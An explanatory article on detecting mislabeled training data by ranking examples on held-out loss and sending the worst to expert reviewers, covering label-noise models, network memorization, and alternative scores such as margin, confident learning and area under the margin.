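# Finding Mislabeled Training Examples by Loss Ranking and Expert Review

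## Labels, loss and the review procedure

Loss ranking is a way to find wrong labels in training data for machine-learning models. A team trains a model on the data, sorts the examples by how badly the model's predictions fit their labels, and gives the worst cases to people who can judge what the labels should be. The ranking is useful because a training set may hold hundreds of thousands of labels, while a specialist may only have time to check a few hundred.

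### Training and loss

In supervised training, a model learns from labeled examples, such as a photograph with the word "cat", a news story with the section it belongs in, or a scan with a diagnosis. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, produces a probability for every class, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The training program compares these probabilities with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the labeled class gets a little more probability next time. It usually goes through the whole dataset many times. The program has no other evidence of the right answer, so it adjusts the model toward a wrong label just as it would toward a correct one.

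The loss is a number measuring how badly a prediction fits the given label. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the labeled class:

loss = −ln p(labeled class)

Suppose a photograph is labeled "cat" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. The loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. For a second photograph with the same label, the model gives "cat" only 0.02 and puts the rest of its probability on other classes. The loss is then 3.91, about 37 times as large. The loss is 0 when the model gives the labeled class all of its probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. For comparison, a model that favors none of four classes and gives each the same probability has a loss of 1.39 whatever the label.

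A high loss doesn't show whether the label or the model is wrong. The second photograph, labeled "cat", may show a dog, or it may show a cat that the model fails to recognize because the animal is half hidden under a blanket. Someone has to look at the photograph to find out which.

### Label noise

Label noise is the presence of incorrect labels in a dataset. The survey *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014) traces it to four main sources. The labeler may have too little information, as when some of a patient's test results are missing. Labelers, including experts, make mistakes. Some tasks are subjective, so experts disagree. Clerical errors also occur, such as an accidental click in a spam filter.

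The share of wrong labels depends heavily on who or what supplied them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses several image sets in which the wrong labels could be counted. In CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs in ten classes, about 51 people labeled each image. When one of those labels was drawn at random for each image, 5.1% were wrong. CIFAR-10N covers other photographs from the same collection, and in one set with a single human label per image, 17.2% of the labels were wrong. Food-101N takes its labels from the web searches that found the pictures, and human checkers judged 18.4% of those labels wrong.

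Researchers usually describe label noise with one of three models, which differ in what the chance of an error depends on. Below, y is the class an example should have, ỹ is the label it has, and K is the number of classes.

Random noise, also called symmetric noise, gives every label the same chance δ of being wrong and makes all the wrong classes equally likely:

P(ỹ = j | y = i) = 1 − δ if j = i, and δ/(K − 1) if j ≠ i

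With ten classes and δ = 0.2, an example of a cat has an 80% chance of being labeled "cat" and a 2.2% chance of getting each of the nine other labels, including "truck".

Class-dependent noise replaces the single δ with a table T, where T_ij is the chance that an example of class i carries the label j. Cats can then be mislabeled as dogs fairly often and as trucks almost never. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives crowdsourced image labeling as the typical case, because crowd workers confuse classes that look alike. The way people collect labels can also cause this noise. Frénay and Verleysen give the example of a medical study that compares patients with healthy controls. A biopsy may settle the diagnosis for the patients, but it is too invasive for the controls, who get a less reliable test and therefore more wrong labels.

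Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error also depends on the individual example x, so the model is P(ỹ | x, y). *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) shows a photograph of a dog with its contrast reduced step by step. The fur, snout and ears disappear, and what remains could pass for the silhouette of a black cat. The altered photograph has a high chance of being labeled "cat", unlike a photograph of a dog in good light.

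It matters which noise model fits the data. A random error may put "truck" on a clear picture of a cat, and any decent classifier will give that label a high loss. Instance-dependent errors collect on pictures that are hard for both annotators and the classifier. Islam and colleagues also found that two popular methods for training on noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, could fail on noise from degraded images but did not fail in the same way on comparable amounts of noise from unreliable raters. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, thought it unsettled which kind of noise real datasets contain, but Islam and colleagues regard instance-dependent errors as the realistic case.

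### The procedure

The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Train a model on the dataset with the labels it has.
2. Score every example by its loss. A held-out prediction is best for this: a prediction for an example by a model whose training data did not include that example.
3. Rank the examples from highest loss to lowest.
4. Review the top of the list. People with the knowledge to judge the labels inspect as many of these flagged examples as the budget allows.
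5. Correct the labels that the reviewers find wrong, or remove the example if no label fits it. Leave the others alone.
6. Retrain on the repaired data, and go back to step 2 if the last batch contained enough errors to justify another.

Held-out predictions are preferred in step 2 because a model can memorize a training label that it could not have inferred from the other data. Once it has memorized a wrong label, the loss on that label is small. Step 6 is there because the first model learned from wrong labels as well as right ones. Frénay and Verleysen call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, since finding bad labels requires a good classifier, but bad labels prevent one from being trained. Each round of corrections should produce a somewhat better model for ranking in the next round.

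Two figures measure how well a round went. The hit rate is the share of flagged examples that reviewers confirm as mislabeled. Recall is the share of all mislabeled examples that were flagged. Reviewers' decisions give the hit rate directly, but measuring recall requires knowing how many mislabeled examples were not flagged. Many experiments therefore plant errors on purpose.

*An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) applies nearly the whole loop to such a dataset. The researchers recorded each image's loss throughout training, used a clustering program to separate probably correct labels from probably incorrect ones, and reviewed the latter by hand. A model trained on the noisy labels reached 95.93% accuracy at best. After review and retraining, accuracy rose to 96.50%, compared with 96.57% for a model trained on the clean labels. The review thus recovered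 most of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, although that loss was less than one percentage point.

### Where the method came from

Using a classifier to check its own training data predates modern neural networks. In 1972, Wilson cleaned a dataset by keeping each example only if its label matched the majority class of its three nearest neighbors. Human review entered in the 1990s, with work on handwriting. In *Computer Aided Cleaning of Large Databases for Character Recognition* (1992), Matic, Guyon and colleagues proposed sending suspicious characters to a human expert for relabeling. According to Frénay and Verleysen, the paper also showed that excessive cleaning can make a classifier worse.

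Isabelle Guyon, Nada Matić and Vladimir Vapnik developed the approach further in a 1996 book chapter. They called a pattern informative if it was hard to predict for a model trained on the preceding patterns, and they measured this surprise as −log P(Y = y | X = x). This is the cross-entropy loss, and it was a held-out loss because the model had not yet trained on the pattern. A human operator reviewed any pattern above a threshold, because the score cannot distinguish garbage, which should be removed, from rare but valid shapes, which are some of the most useful examples in the set. Guyon, Matić and Vapnik acknowledged as a weakness that the scores depended on the order in which the patterns arrived.

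Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, removed both the order effect and the human review. They divided the training data into parts, trained several different learning algorithms on all the parts but one, and used the resulting classifiers to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeated this for every part, so each example had one held-out prediction from each algorithm. A majority filter discarded an example if more than half of the classifiers' predictions differed from its label, and a consensus filter discarded it only if all of them did. They then trained a final model on the remaining examples.

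The tests used errors planted between classes that domain experts said people tend to confuse. One dataset held satellite measurements of land cover, with 3,063 training examples. At the lowest noise level, an average run contained 106 planted errors. The consensus filter discarded about 266 examples, including 92 of the planted errors, so its recall was 87% and its hit rate, counting only planted errors, was 35%. The majority filter caught 101 of the planted errors but discarded 569 examples. Some of the other discarded examples may have been genuine mistakes in the original maps, which nobody had checked. At the 20% noise level, majority filtering raised the accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier from 76.5% to 85.0%, close to the 87.3% it reached with no planted errors.

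Filtering worked badly on Brodley and Friedl's fifth dataset, which recorded bush fires in north-west Victoria, Australia. Each day was graded 1 for no fire, or 2 to 8 for fires from minor to severe. Before Brodley and Friedl had added any errors, the filters marked almost all the fire days as mislabeled. The majority filter kept only 49 of the 972 fire days in the training data. The failure was easy to miss because the accuracy of a decision tree rose from 62.0% to 70.6%. About 70% of the days had no fire, and the tree trained on the filtered data predicted no fire nearly every time. Brodley and Friedl suspected that either the weather measurements could not distinguish the grades or the grading was too subjective for any filter to work. A person reading through the discarded days would have noticed the problem at once, which is a fair argument for keeping step 4.

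### An easy case: AG News

The best-known demonstration of the modern version is a software tutorial, Rubrix's *Clean labels using your model loss*. It uses AG News, a collection of more than 100,000 short news items in four classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The tutorial takes a language model already trained on this collection, computes the loss of every training item and sorts the items from highest loss to lowest. The top item, with a loss of 8.83, is a report of two bombs near a military convoy in Baghdad. It is labeled Sports, a class to which the model gave a probability of about 1 in 7,000. Further down the list, a story about job cuts at Jaguar is also labeled Sports, and one about a superbike race is labeled Sci/Tech.

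The Rubrix team checked the 100 items with the highest loss by hand in less than ten minutes and judged every one mislabeled. *Clean labels using your model's loss*, a version of the tutorial for Rubrix's successor, Argilla, gives the count as 50 items in under five minutes. It also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in 2020 that anyone who sorts a dataset by loss is "guaranteed to find something unexpected, strange and helpful". His claim is weaker than saying that every high-loss item will be mislabeled, and probably safer.

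AG News is only one dataset, and its labels are easy to check. A reviewer needs about six seconds and no special knowledge to see that a story about a bombing is wrongly labeled as sport. The 100 items make up less than a tenth of one percent of the collection, so the result doesn't measure recall, and the team reports "many potential errors" in the next 400 items without giving a count. The losses also came from the model's own training data. The method worked here because the model had evidently not memorized these labels, but another model might have. *Wake Vision* (2024), which introduced an image dataset for very small devices, reports a much lower success rate. Its developers flagged labels with confident learning, a related technique that uses predicted probabilities, and manual inspection confirmed only 12 to 16% of the flags as real errors.

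### Preference pairs

Much of the human feedback used to train language models comes as preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers train a reward model on these pairs to score responses, then use the scores to steer a language model toward the kind of response people choose. The reward gap is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is high when the gap is far below zero, so the same loop of loss ranking and expert review can run on preference pairs.

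It is less obvious what the reviewer of a pair should check. The three noise models assume that each example has a correct label, which the noise corrupts. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by giving one class probability 1 for each example and every other class probability 0. Suppose that ten people compare a brief answer to a medical question with a longer one full of caveats, and six prefer the brief one. Islam and colleagues represent such divided votes as a distribution over the labels, here 0.6 and 0.4, under which the four who chose the longer answer need not have made a mistake. Annotators do make errors in preference data, such as clicking the wrong button or overlooking a false statement. But a reviewer cannot tell from a high loss alone whether a label is an error or is contested, meaning that careful,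 competent people disagree about it for reasons other than a mistake.

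## Why wrong labels tend to have high loss, and when they do not

Loss ranking depends on wrong labels being harder to predict than correct ones. They usually are, because a model can infer correct labels from similar examples but has no basis for inferring most wrong ones. But a neural network can also lower its loss by memorizing individual labels, and with enough training it memorizes wrong labels as well as correct ones.

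### Networks can fit any labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how far memorization can go. They replaced every label on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 with a random one, so no pattern connected the photographs to their labels, and trained standard image networks on the result. One network, a small version of the Inception design, still reached 100% accuracy on its training labels. On new photographs it was right 9.78% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network trained on random labels reproduced 95.20% of them.

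They also randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, which is closer to what a team with a partly mislabeled dataset faces. The networks again fit every label. A model that does this assigns nearly all its probability to each example's given label, right or wrong, so the loss is close to zero throughout the dataset and sorting by it does little to separate wrong labels from correct ones.

### Shared patterns come first

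A network fits some labels faster than others. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times for one epoch (one pass through the data), each time from a different random starting point. With real labels, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. With random labels, the examples differed much less in difficulty. The researchers concluded that the easy examples follow simple patterns that a network learns within the first epoch.

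They then randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on separate, correctly labeled images peaked before accuracy on the training labels became high, then declined. The networks had learned the general patterns first and fitted the random labels later. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, slowed the memorization of random labels with little effect on what the networks learned from real ones.

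Wrong labels tend to have high loss when correct labels outnumber them among similar examples. With cross-entropy loss, each example pulls the prediction toward its label with a strength equal to 1 minus the probability the model currently gives that label. Suppose 80 of 100 similar cat photographs are labeled "cat" and 20 are labeled "dog", and a two-class model starts with a probability of 0.5 for each class. Each label pulls with strength 0.5, for a total of 40 toward "cat" and 10 toward "dog", so the prediction moves toward "cat" for all 100 photographs, including the mislabeled ones. The pulls balance when "cat" has a probability of 0.8, because 80 × 0.2 and 20 × 0.8 are both 16. The loss is then 0.22 on each correct label and 1.61 on each wrong one.

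A model that could use only the features that photographs of cats share would keep a high loss on cats mislabeled "dog". A large network can also use details peculiar to one photograph, such as a shadow on the wall behind the cat. At this stage of training, the mislabeled examples individually have the strongest influence on the network's updates, and that influence trains it to connect such details with the label "dog". As the network learns these connections, the loss on the wrong labels falls and the mislabeled examples move down the ranking.

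Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that this sequence occurs even in a linear classifier separating two clusters of points in a high-dimensional space. They also observed it in a ResNet-34 network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled photographs, then eventually memorized the wrong labels. Many methods for training on noisy data now rely on the assumption that an example whose training loss stays small is very likely to have a correct label, which *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls the small-loss hypothesis.

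### Heavy noise, language models and an exception

The arithmetic above requires only that the true class be the most common label among similar examples, even if most of the labels are wrong. Suppose that 80% of the labels in MNIST are wrong and that the errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits. Then 20% of the images of a 7 are labeled "7", and about 9% are labeled with each of the other digits. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, replaced every MNIST label with a wrong digit. Their network was right on only 0.5% of the test images, far below the 10% expected from random guessing. It had evidently learned the only pattern left in the labels, that an image is never labeled with its true digit.

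Language models can also learn the general pattern first and memorize the wrong labels later. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had a wrong answer. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabeled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong answers. Even when it had memorized these almost perfectly, the researchers could still read the correct digit from an intermediate layer about half the time, and only the final layer replaced it with the memorized digit. The loss is computed from the model's output, which no longer showed the correct digit.

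Developers more often fine-tune a language model, which means further training an already trained model on a particular task. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the effect of flipping the labels of positive and negative reviews. GPT-2's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.7% with 20% of the labels flipped, and to 75.5% with 40% flipped. The accuracy of Qwen2, a model with half a billion parameters, fell from 94.4% to 90.7% and then to 57.7%. With 20% flipped, both models would still contradict about nine in ten flipped labels on reviews they had not trained on. With 40% flipped, Qwen2 was not much better than chance, so a loss ranking from it would be nearly useless.

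The fine-tuning method also matters. According to the same paper, Kim and colleagues had found that methods such as LoRA, which train a small set of added parameters and leave the rest of the model fixed, withstand wrong labels better than full fine-tuning. They attributed this to a smaller capacity to memorize.

A network can also fit wrong labels before correct ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In the first epochs, the networks fit the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones. Each update averaged over the whole training set (full-batch training), and they argue that a wrong label can then supply a larger signal per example than a correct one. They saw the same early order on MNIST. Arpit and colleagues had found that networks learned patterns first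 on MNIST when trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which updates the model on small random batches. The order therefore seems to depend on the training procedure as well as the data, and a team with an unusual procedure should check it by deliberately mislabeling a few examples.

### Early stopping and held-out predictions

One remedy is to compute the losses before the model memorizes the wrong labels. A team can track accuracy on a separate validation set, stop training when it peaks, and rank the training examples by their loss under that model. Scores based on loss throughout training use the same signal without relying on a single stopping point.

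The drawback of early stopping is that the model has not yet learned the difficult correct examples either. Liu and colleagues note that the examples with small losses at this stage tend to be the easy ones. The top of the ranking will therefore mix wrong labels with correct ones that the model would have learned with more training.

Held-out predictions deal with memorization more directly. The standard way to get them is cross-validation, which Brodley and Friedl used. It leaves out each part of the data in turn and trains on the rest. With five parts, this takes five training runs, each on 80% of the data.

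The reason this works is clearest from the definition of memorization given by Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. For an example i with label y:

mem(i) = P(a model trained on all the data predicts y) − P(a model trained on all the data except i predicts y)

The probabilities are over the randomness in training. Suppose 99% of the models trained on a mislabeled photograph predict its given label, and 2% of the models trained without it do. Its memorization value is the difference, 0.97. Training loss reflects the first probability, which is high for almost every example after long training, while held-out loss reflects the second.

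With a pre-trained language model, the procedure can be simpler. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) describes fine-tuning on a dataset's training split, then ranking the items in the validation or test split by loss. Its method also combines three models from separate training runs, because each is expected to pick up different accidental patterns from the noise in its training data. Models used to score held-out items still memorize wrong labels in their own training data, so a mislabeled photograph may have low held-out loss if the training data contains a near-duplicate with the same wrong label.

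### Wrong labels with low loss

Wrong labels can also have low loss when annotators repeat the same mistake. If they label 5% of the photographs of young deer "horse", a model that has learned these frequencies gives "horse" a probability of 0.05 on a new photograph of a young deer, so the wrong label has a loss of 3.00 and stands out. At 30%, the loss is only 1.20. At 60%, the wrong label has a loss of 0.51 and the correct label "deer" has a loss of 0.92, so the ranking puts the correct labels above the wrong ones. Held-out prediction does not help, since the model learned the mistake from other examples. This can happen even if every other deer is labeled correctly, because the wrong labels need to exceed half only within a group that the model can recognize, such as young deer.

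*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) found cases of this kind by comparing models that had trained on an image with models that had not. For some wrong human labels, both groups assigned the wrong label a probability above 0.6. A tight cluster of these images showed deer, often labeled "horse". More generally, Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, explain that when a model and the annotators misread the same kind of item, they agree, so nothing prompts a check.

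Real label errors are more often learnable in this way than the random errors in the founding experiments. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human mistakes on CIFAR-10 with synthetic noise at the same rate and found that networks memorized the human mistakes more easily, because people tend to err on misleading or ambiguous pictures. The same difference appears in text. In *NoiseBench* (2024), where the task was to find names of people, places and the like, models learned general patterns before they fitted simulated errors, but they began fitting real errors from the start. In *AlleNoise* (2024), another text dataset, the measure of memorized wrong labels rose as high as 70% for real errors but stayed between 2% and 8% for two fairly elaborate kinds of synthetic noise. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) had already reported that networks may not learn patterns first when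 the wrong labels come from web searches, which makes early stopping less effective. Recall measured on planted random errors is therefore likely to overstate recall on a real dataset.

A better model does not necessarily solve the problem. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined 1,428 ImageNet photographs for which a majority of crowd workers had chosen a different label from the one given. They scored 34 published models, trained on a separate set of photographs, against both the original wrong labels and the corrected ones. The rankings nearly reversed. NASNet-large, a large network, fell from 1st on the wrong labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to 1st.

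| Model | Matches original wrong label (rank) | Matches corrected label (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.61% (1) | 66.32% (29) |
| ResNet-18 | 6.51% (34) | 82.42% (1) |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch version | 13.52% (20) | 73.74% (2) |
| ResNet-50, Keras version | 14.85% (9) | 66.81% (28) |
| AlexNet | 11.06% (31) | 58.96% (34) |

NASNet-large, which had the best score on the given labels, reproduced the wrong label on 280 of the photographs, and ResNet-18 did so on 93. An image is unlikely to be near the top of a loss ranking if the model's first choice is its wrong label, so ranking by NASNet-large's loss would have missed about three times as many of these errors as ranking by ResNet-18's.

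Northcutt and colleagues offer two explanations. Smaller networks may be less able to learn the systematic part of the label noise. Researchers may also have selected the newer designs for their accuracy on this very validation set, which includes the wrong labels. The study does not establish which is right, but size alone cannot explain the rankings, because the PyTorch and Keras versions of ResNet-50 share a design yet rank 2nd and 28th on the corrected labels. AlexNet, an older network, matches few of the wrong labels and still ranks last on the corrected ones.

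The choice of photographs also affects the comparison. A ResNet-50 model had flagged them, and the correction that the crowd workers considered was the class this model predicted. This favors networks whose predictions resemble the ResNet-50's. The set could also easily omit wrong labels that the ResNet-50 had learned, so the comparison may not include the errors that are hardest to find.

### Correct labels with high loss

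Correct labels can also rank high, including some for examples near the boundary between two classes. If a model gives the correct class 0.45 and a similar class 0.55, the loss is 0.80, well above that of a typical correct label but far below the 4.61 of a label with a probability of 0.01. These examples therefore tend to rank near the middle. Unusual examples can rank higher because a model may be confidently wrong about them. Northcutt and colleagues show a photograph of a runway taken from inside an airplane and a close-up of part of an antique sewing machine. The flagging method marked both as likely errors, but the reviewers found that both labels were correct.

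Feldman's paper explains why such examples are worth keeping. He treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, a few common and most rare, such as bird species photographed from various angles. A dataset of n examples will contain some subpopulations only once. Suppose one photograph shows a rare species in an odd pose, and the model cannot predict its label from the other data. If pictures of this kind make up about 1/n of all pictures, more will turn up in use, and memorizing the label will help with them. If they are far rarer, memorizing it gains almost nothing. One photograph is not enough to tell which is true, so the best policy is to memorize the labels of all such singletons, even though some are useless outliers and others are mislabeled.

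Feldman quantifies this for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, meaning the nth most common is 1/n as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. A learner that fails to fit these singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes. The argument holds only if a singleton's given label is more likely to be right than any other label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that memorization can do harm when the noise rate is high. Feldman also excludes mislabeled examples that have many correctly labeled neighbors. The model can infer the right label for these, so their loss is a good guide to errors, but a high held-out loss on a singleton doesn't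 show whether its label is right or wrong.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and estimated each photograph's memorization value by comparing how often models trained with it and models trained without it classified it correctly. About 32% of the photographs had a value of at least 0.3. Removing all of these from training lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. By eye, the most memorized photographs were a mixture of atypical examples and mislabeled ones or outliers. The gap of 0.8 points is modest, but it probably understates the value of the rare correct examples, since the removed set also included mislabeled photographs that made the models less accurate.

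Feldman and Zhang found 1,298 test images, 2.6% of the test set, whose correct classification depended substantially on exactly one training example. In most cases, the training and test images looked alike. A team that deletes high-loss examples without looking at them risks losing such useful training images along with the mislabeled ones.

### Training on the examples with the highest loss

Some training methods treat high loss as a sign that an example is useful for training. Selective Backprop, for instance, saves computation by skipping examples that the model already predicts well. It computes the loss of each example, finds the share p of recent examples with a lower loss, and uses the example for an update with probability p^β. It trains on about half the examples when β = 1 and about a third when β = 2, mostly those with high losses.

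Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, tested the method on CIFAR-10. On the original labels, the version that used a third of the examples needed only a third of the usual updates to reach a target accuracy, and its best test error was 4.39%, against 4.28% for standard training. The researchers then gave random labels to part of the training set:

| Share of examples given random labels | Standard training, test error | Selective Backprop (a third of examples), test error |
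|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.28% | 4.39% |
| 25% | 8.53% | 12.28% |
| 50% | 13.27% | 33.73% |

The method chose mislabeled examples more often than the others, so it trained most heavily on the errors. The milder version, which used half the examples, had an error of 14.66% at the highest noise level. A second method, which favors high-loss examples only when it estimates a benefit, stayed close to standard training but lost its speed advantage.

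Hu and colleagues also tried selecting examples by the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes. Entropy does not depend on the given label. A clear photograph of a cat labeled "truck" has a high loss but low entropy, because the model puts nearly all its probability on "cat", while an example near a class boundary has high entropy. With half the labels randomized, the entropy version reached the target accuracy with half the updates of standard training. It did slightly worse than the loss version when the researchers replaced half the images with random pixels and kept the labels.

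## Scores for ranking suspect examples

The loss on a held-out prediction is the simplest score for ranking suspect labels. Other scores also use a model's probabilities and the given labels, but they compare the labeled class with other classes, adjust for classes that are harder to predict, or track predictions during training. Two reasonable scores can select quite different examples for review.

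Five invented photographs from a larger dataset of cats, dogs and foxes show where the rankings differ. The last three columns give the held-out probability of each class.

| Photograph | Given label | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| B | dog | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| C | fox | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| D | cat | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| E | dog | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

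### Held-out loss

The loss is −ln p(given label), computed from the held-out probability. Photograph A has a loss of 3.22, B 1.27, C 1.14, D 0.65 and E 0.07, so a reviewer would see them in that order. Some papers call the probability of the given label its self-confidence and start with the lowest values. This gives the same order, since the loss rises as the probability falls.

Under random noise, the ranking comes with a theoretical guarantee. Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, considered such noise with K classes and an error rate of δ. If the model's probabilities for an example are within κ of the true label frequencies, then:

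loss of a correct label < −ln(1 − δ − κ)

loss of a wrong label > −ln(δ/(K − 1) + κ)

With ten classes, 20% wrong labels and κ = 0.05, a correct label has a loss below 0.29 and a wrong label has a loss above 2.63. If the model is this accurate on all the examples, every wrong label ranks above every correct one.

With real label noise and real models, the loss can rank examples poorly. It depends only on the probability the model assigns to the given label, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. B therefore ranks above C, although the model's prediction for B is spread across several classes and its prediction for C is clearly "cat". The loss is also not adjusted for how hard each class is. If the model gives correctly labeled foxes a probability of only about 0.4, ordinary foxes will have losses of about 0.9 and will push suspicious cats and dogs down the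 list.

### The margin

The margin compares the given label with its strongest rival. It uses logits, the raw scores z that a classifier computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. The conversion, called softmax, is p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, define the logit margin for an example with label y as:

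margin = (largest logit among the other classes) − z_y

The softmax denominator is the same for every class, so the margin also equals ln(p_rival / p_given). It is positive when some other class has a higher probability than the given label, and negative when the given label has the highest probability. A has a margin of 3.11, C 0.72, B 0.28, D −0.14 and E −3.15. C now ranks above B, which is useful to a reviewer because the model's predictions point to a specific alternative label for C.

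The margin can understate an obvious error when the model splits the probability among several rival classes. Suppose a dataset has 100 dog breeds among its classes, and a photograph of a dog is labeled "truck". The model might give 0.01 to "truck" and 0.05 to the most likely breed. The loss is then 4.61, but the margin is 1.61. A second photograph, with 0.10 on its given label and 0.90 on one rival, has a lower loss, 2.30, but a higher margin, 2.20. The margin therefore ranks the second photograph as more suspect, although the model gives the "truck" label a lower probability.

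With only two classes, loss and margin always produce the same order, because the other class's probability is 1 minus that of the given label. Preference pairs are an example, since the reward gap is this margin with its sign reversed.

### Confident learning

Loss and margin rank examples but do not indicate where to stop reviewing. Confident learning also estimates how many labels are wrong, using the held-out probabilities and the given labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang developed the method in *Confident Learning* (2019) and released it as the software package cleanlab.

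The first step sets a threshold for each class j, equal to the average probability of j among the n_j examples that carry the label j:

t_j = (1/n_j) × Σ p(j | x), summed over the examples x labeled j

Suppose the thresholds for the full animal dataset are 0.85 for "cat", 0.70 for "dog" and 0.40 for "fox". For each example, the program looks for classes whose probability reaches their threshold. It counts the example as probably belonging to the most probable of these classes, or leaves the example out if there are none.

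Photograph A reaches the threshold only for "dog", so it counts as a dog labeled "cat". E counts as a correctly labeled dog. B and C reach no threshold, so they are not counted. The model gives D its highest probability, 0.52, for "cat", but that is low for a cat, while the 0.45 it gives for "fox" is above average for a fox. D therefore counts as a fox labeled "cat".

| Photograph | Loss (rank) | Margin (rank) | Confident learning |
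|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.22 (1) | 3.11 (1) | flagged, probably dog |
| B | 1.27 (2) | 0.28 (3) | left out |
| C | 1.14 (3) | 0.72 (2) | left out |
| D | 0.65 (4) | −0.14 (4) | flagged, probably fox |
| E | 0.07 (5) | −3.15 (5) | counted as correct |

A team with time to review only two photographs would choose A and B if it ranked by loss, A and C if it ranked by margin, and A and D if it used confident learning.

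The counts form a table with a row for each given label and a column for each estimated true label. Suppose 1,000 photographs are labeled "cat", and the program counts 720 of them as cats, 60 as dogs and 20 as foxes, leaving out 200. It scales this row up to 1,000, which gives 900, 75 and 25, so an estimated 100 of the "cat" labels are wrong. This assumes that wrong labels are as common among the 200 omitted photographs as among the 800 counted ones. The program scales every row this way and divides by the size of the dataset to estimate how often each combination of given and true label occurs. The team can review the 80 photographs counted as dogs or foxes, or the 100 photographs labeled "cat" with the lowest self-confidence.

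Northcutt and colleagues proved that the counts are exactly right under certain conditions, some of which allow for errors in the model's probabilities. The proof assumes class-dependent noise, meaning that the chance of a labeling error depends only on the example's true class. This assumption fails when blurred or ambiguous photographs are mislabeled more often than clear ones. The table can also reveal poorly designed classes. In ImageNet, it indicated that 645 images of missiles were labeled "projectile". Since a missile is a projectile, one class contains the other, and correcting the 645 labels one at a time would not fix that.

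### Scores over training time

A network usually learns shared patterns before it memorizes individual wrong labels, so several scores use predictions recorded throughout training. Most of these scores need only one ordinary training run, while getting held-out predictions for a whole dataset takes several.

#### Area under the margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, average the margin over training. They subtract in the opposite direction from Pickler and colleagues, so a low value is suspicious. For an example x with label y, after T epochs:

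AUM(x, y) = (1/T) × Σ_t [ z_y(t) − (largest other logit at epoch t) ]

If a bird is labeled "dog", the many correctly labeled birds keep its "bird" logit above its "dog" logit for most of training, which makes its AUM strongly negative. A correctly labeled dog of an unusual breed may have a low margin at first, but the other dogs in the training set raise its "dog" logit.

Zero is a poor cutoff for AUM because many correctly labeled examples can fall below it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labeled examples had a negative AUM when 40% of the labels were wrong. The researchers therefore set the cutoff using examples they mislabel on purpose. From N examples in c classes, they choose N/(c + 1) at random and assign them to an extra, artificial class. With 45,000 photographs in ten classes, that is about 4,090. The network can learn the artificial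 label only by memorizing each photograph, so the AUM values of these photographs are typical of memorized labels. The cutoff is the 99th percentile of these values, and any remaining example at or below it counts as mislabeled.

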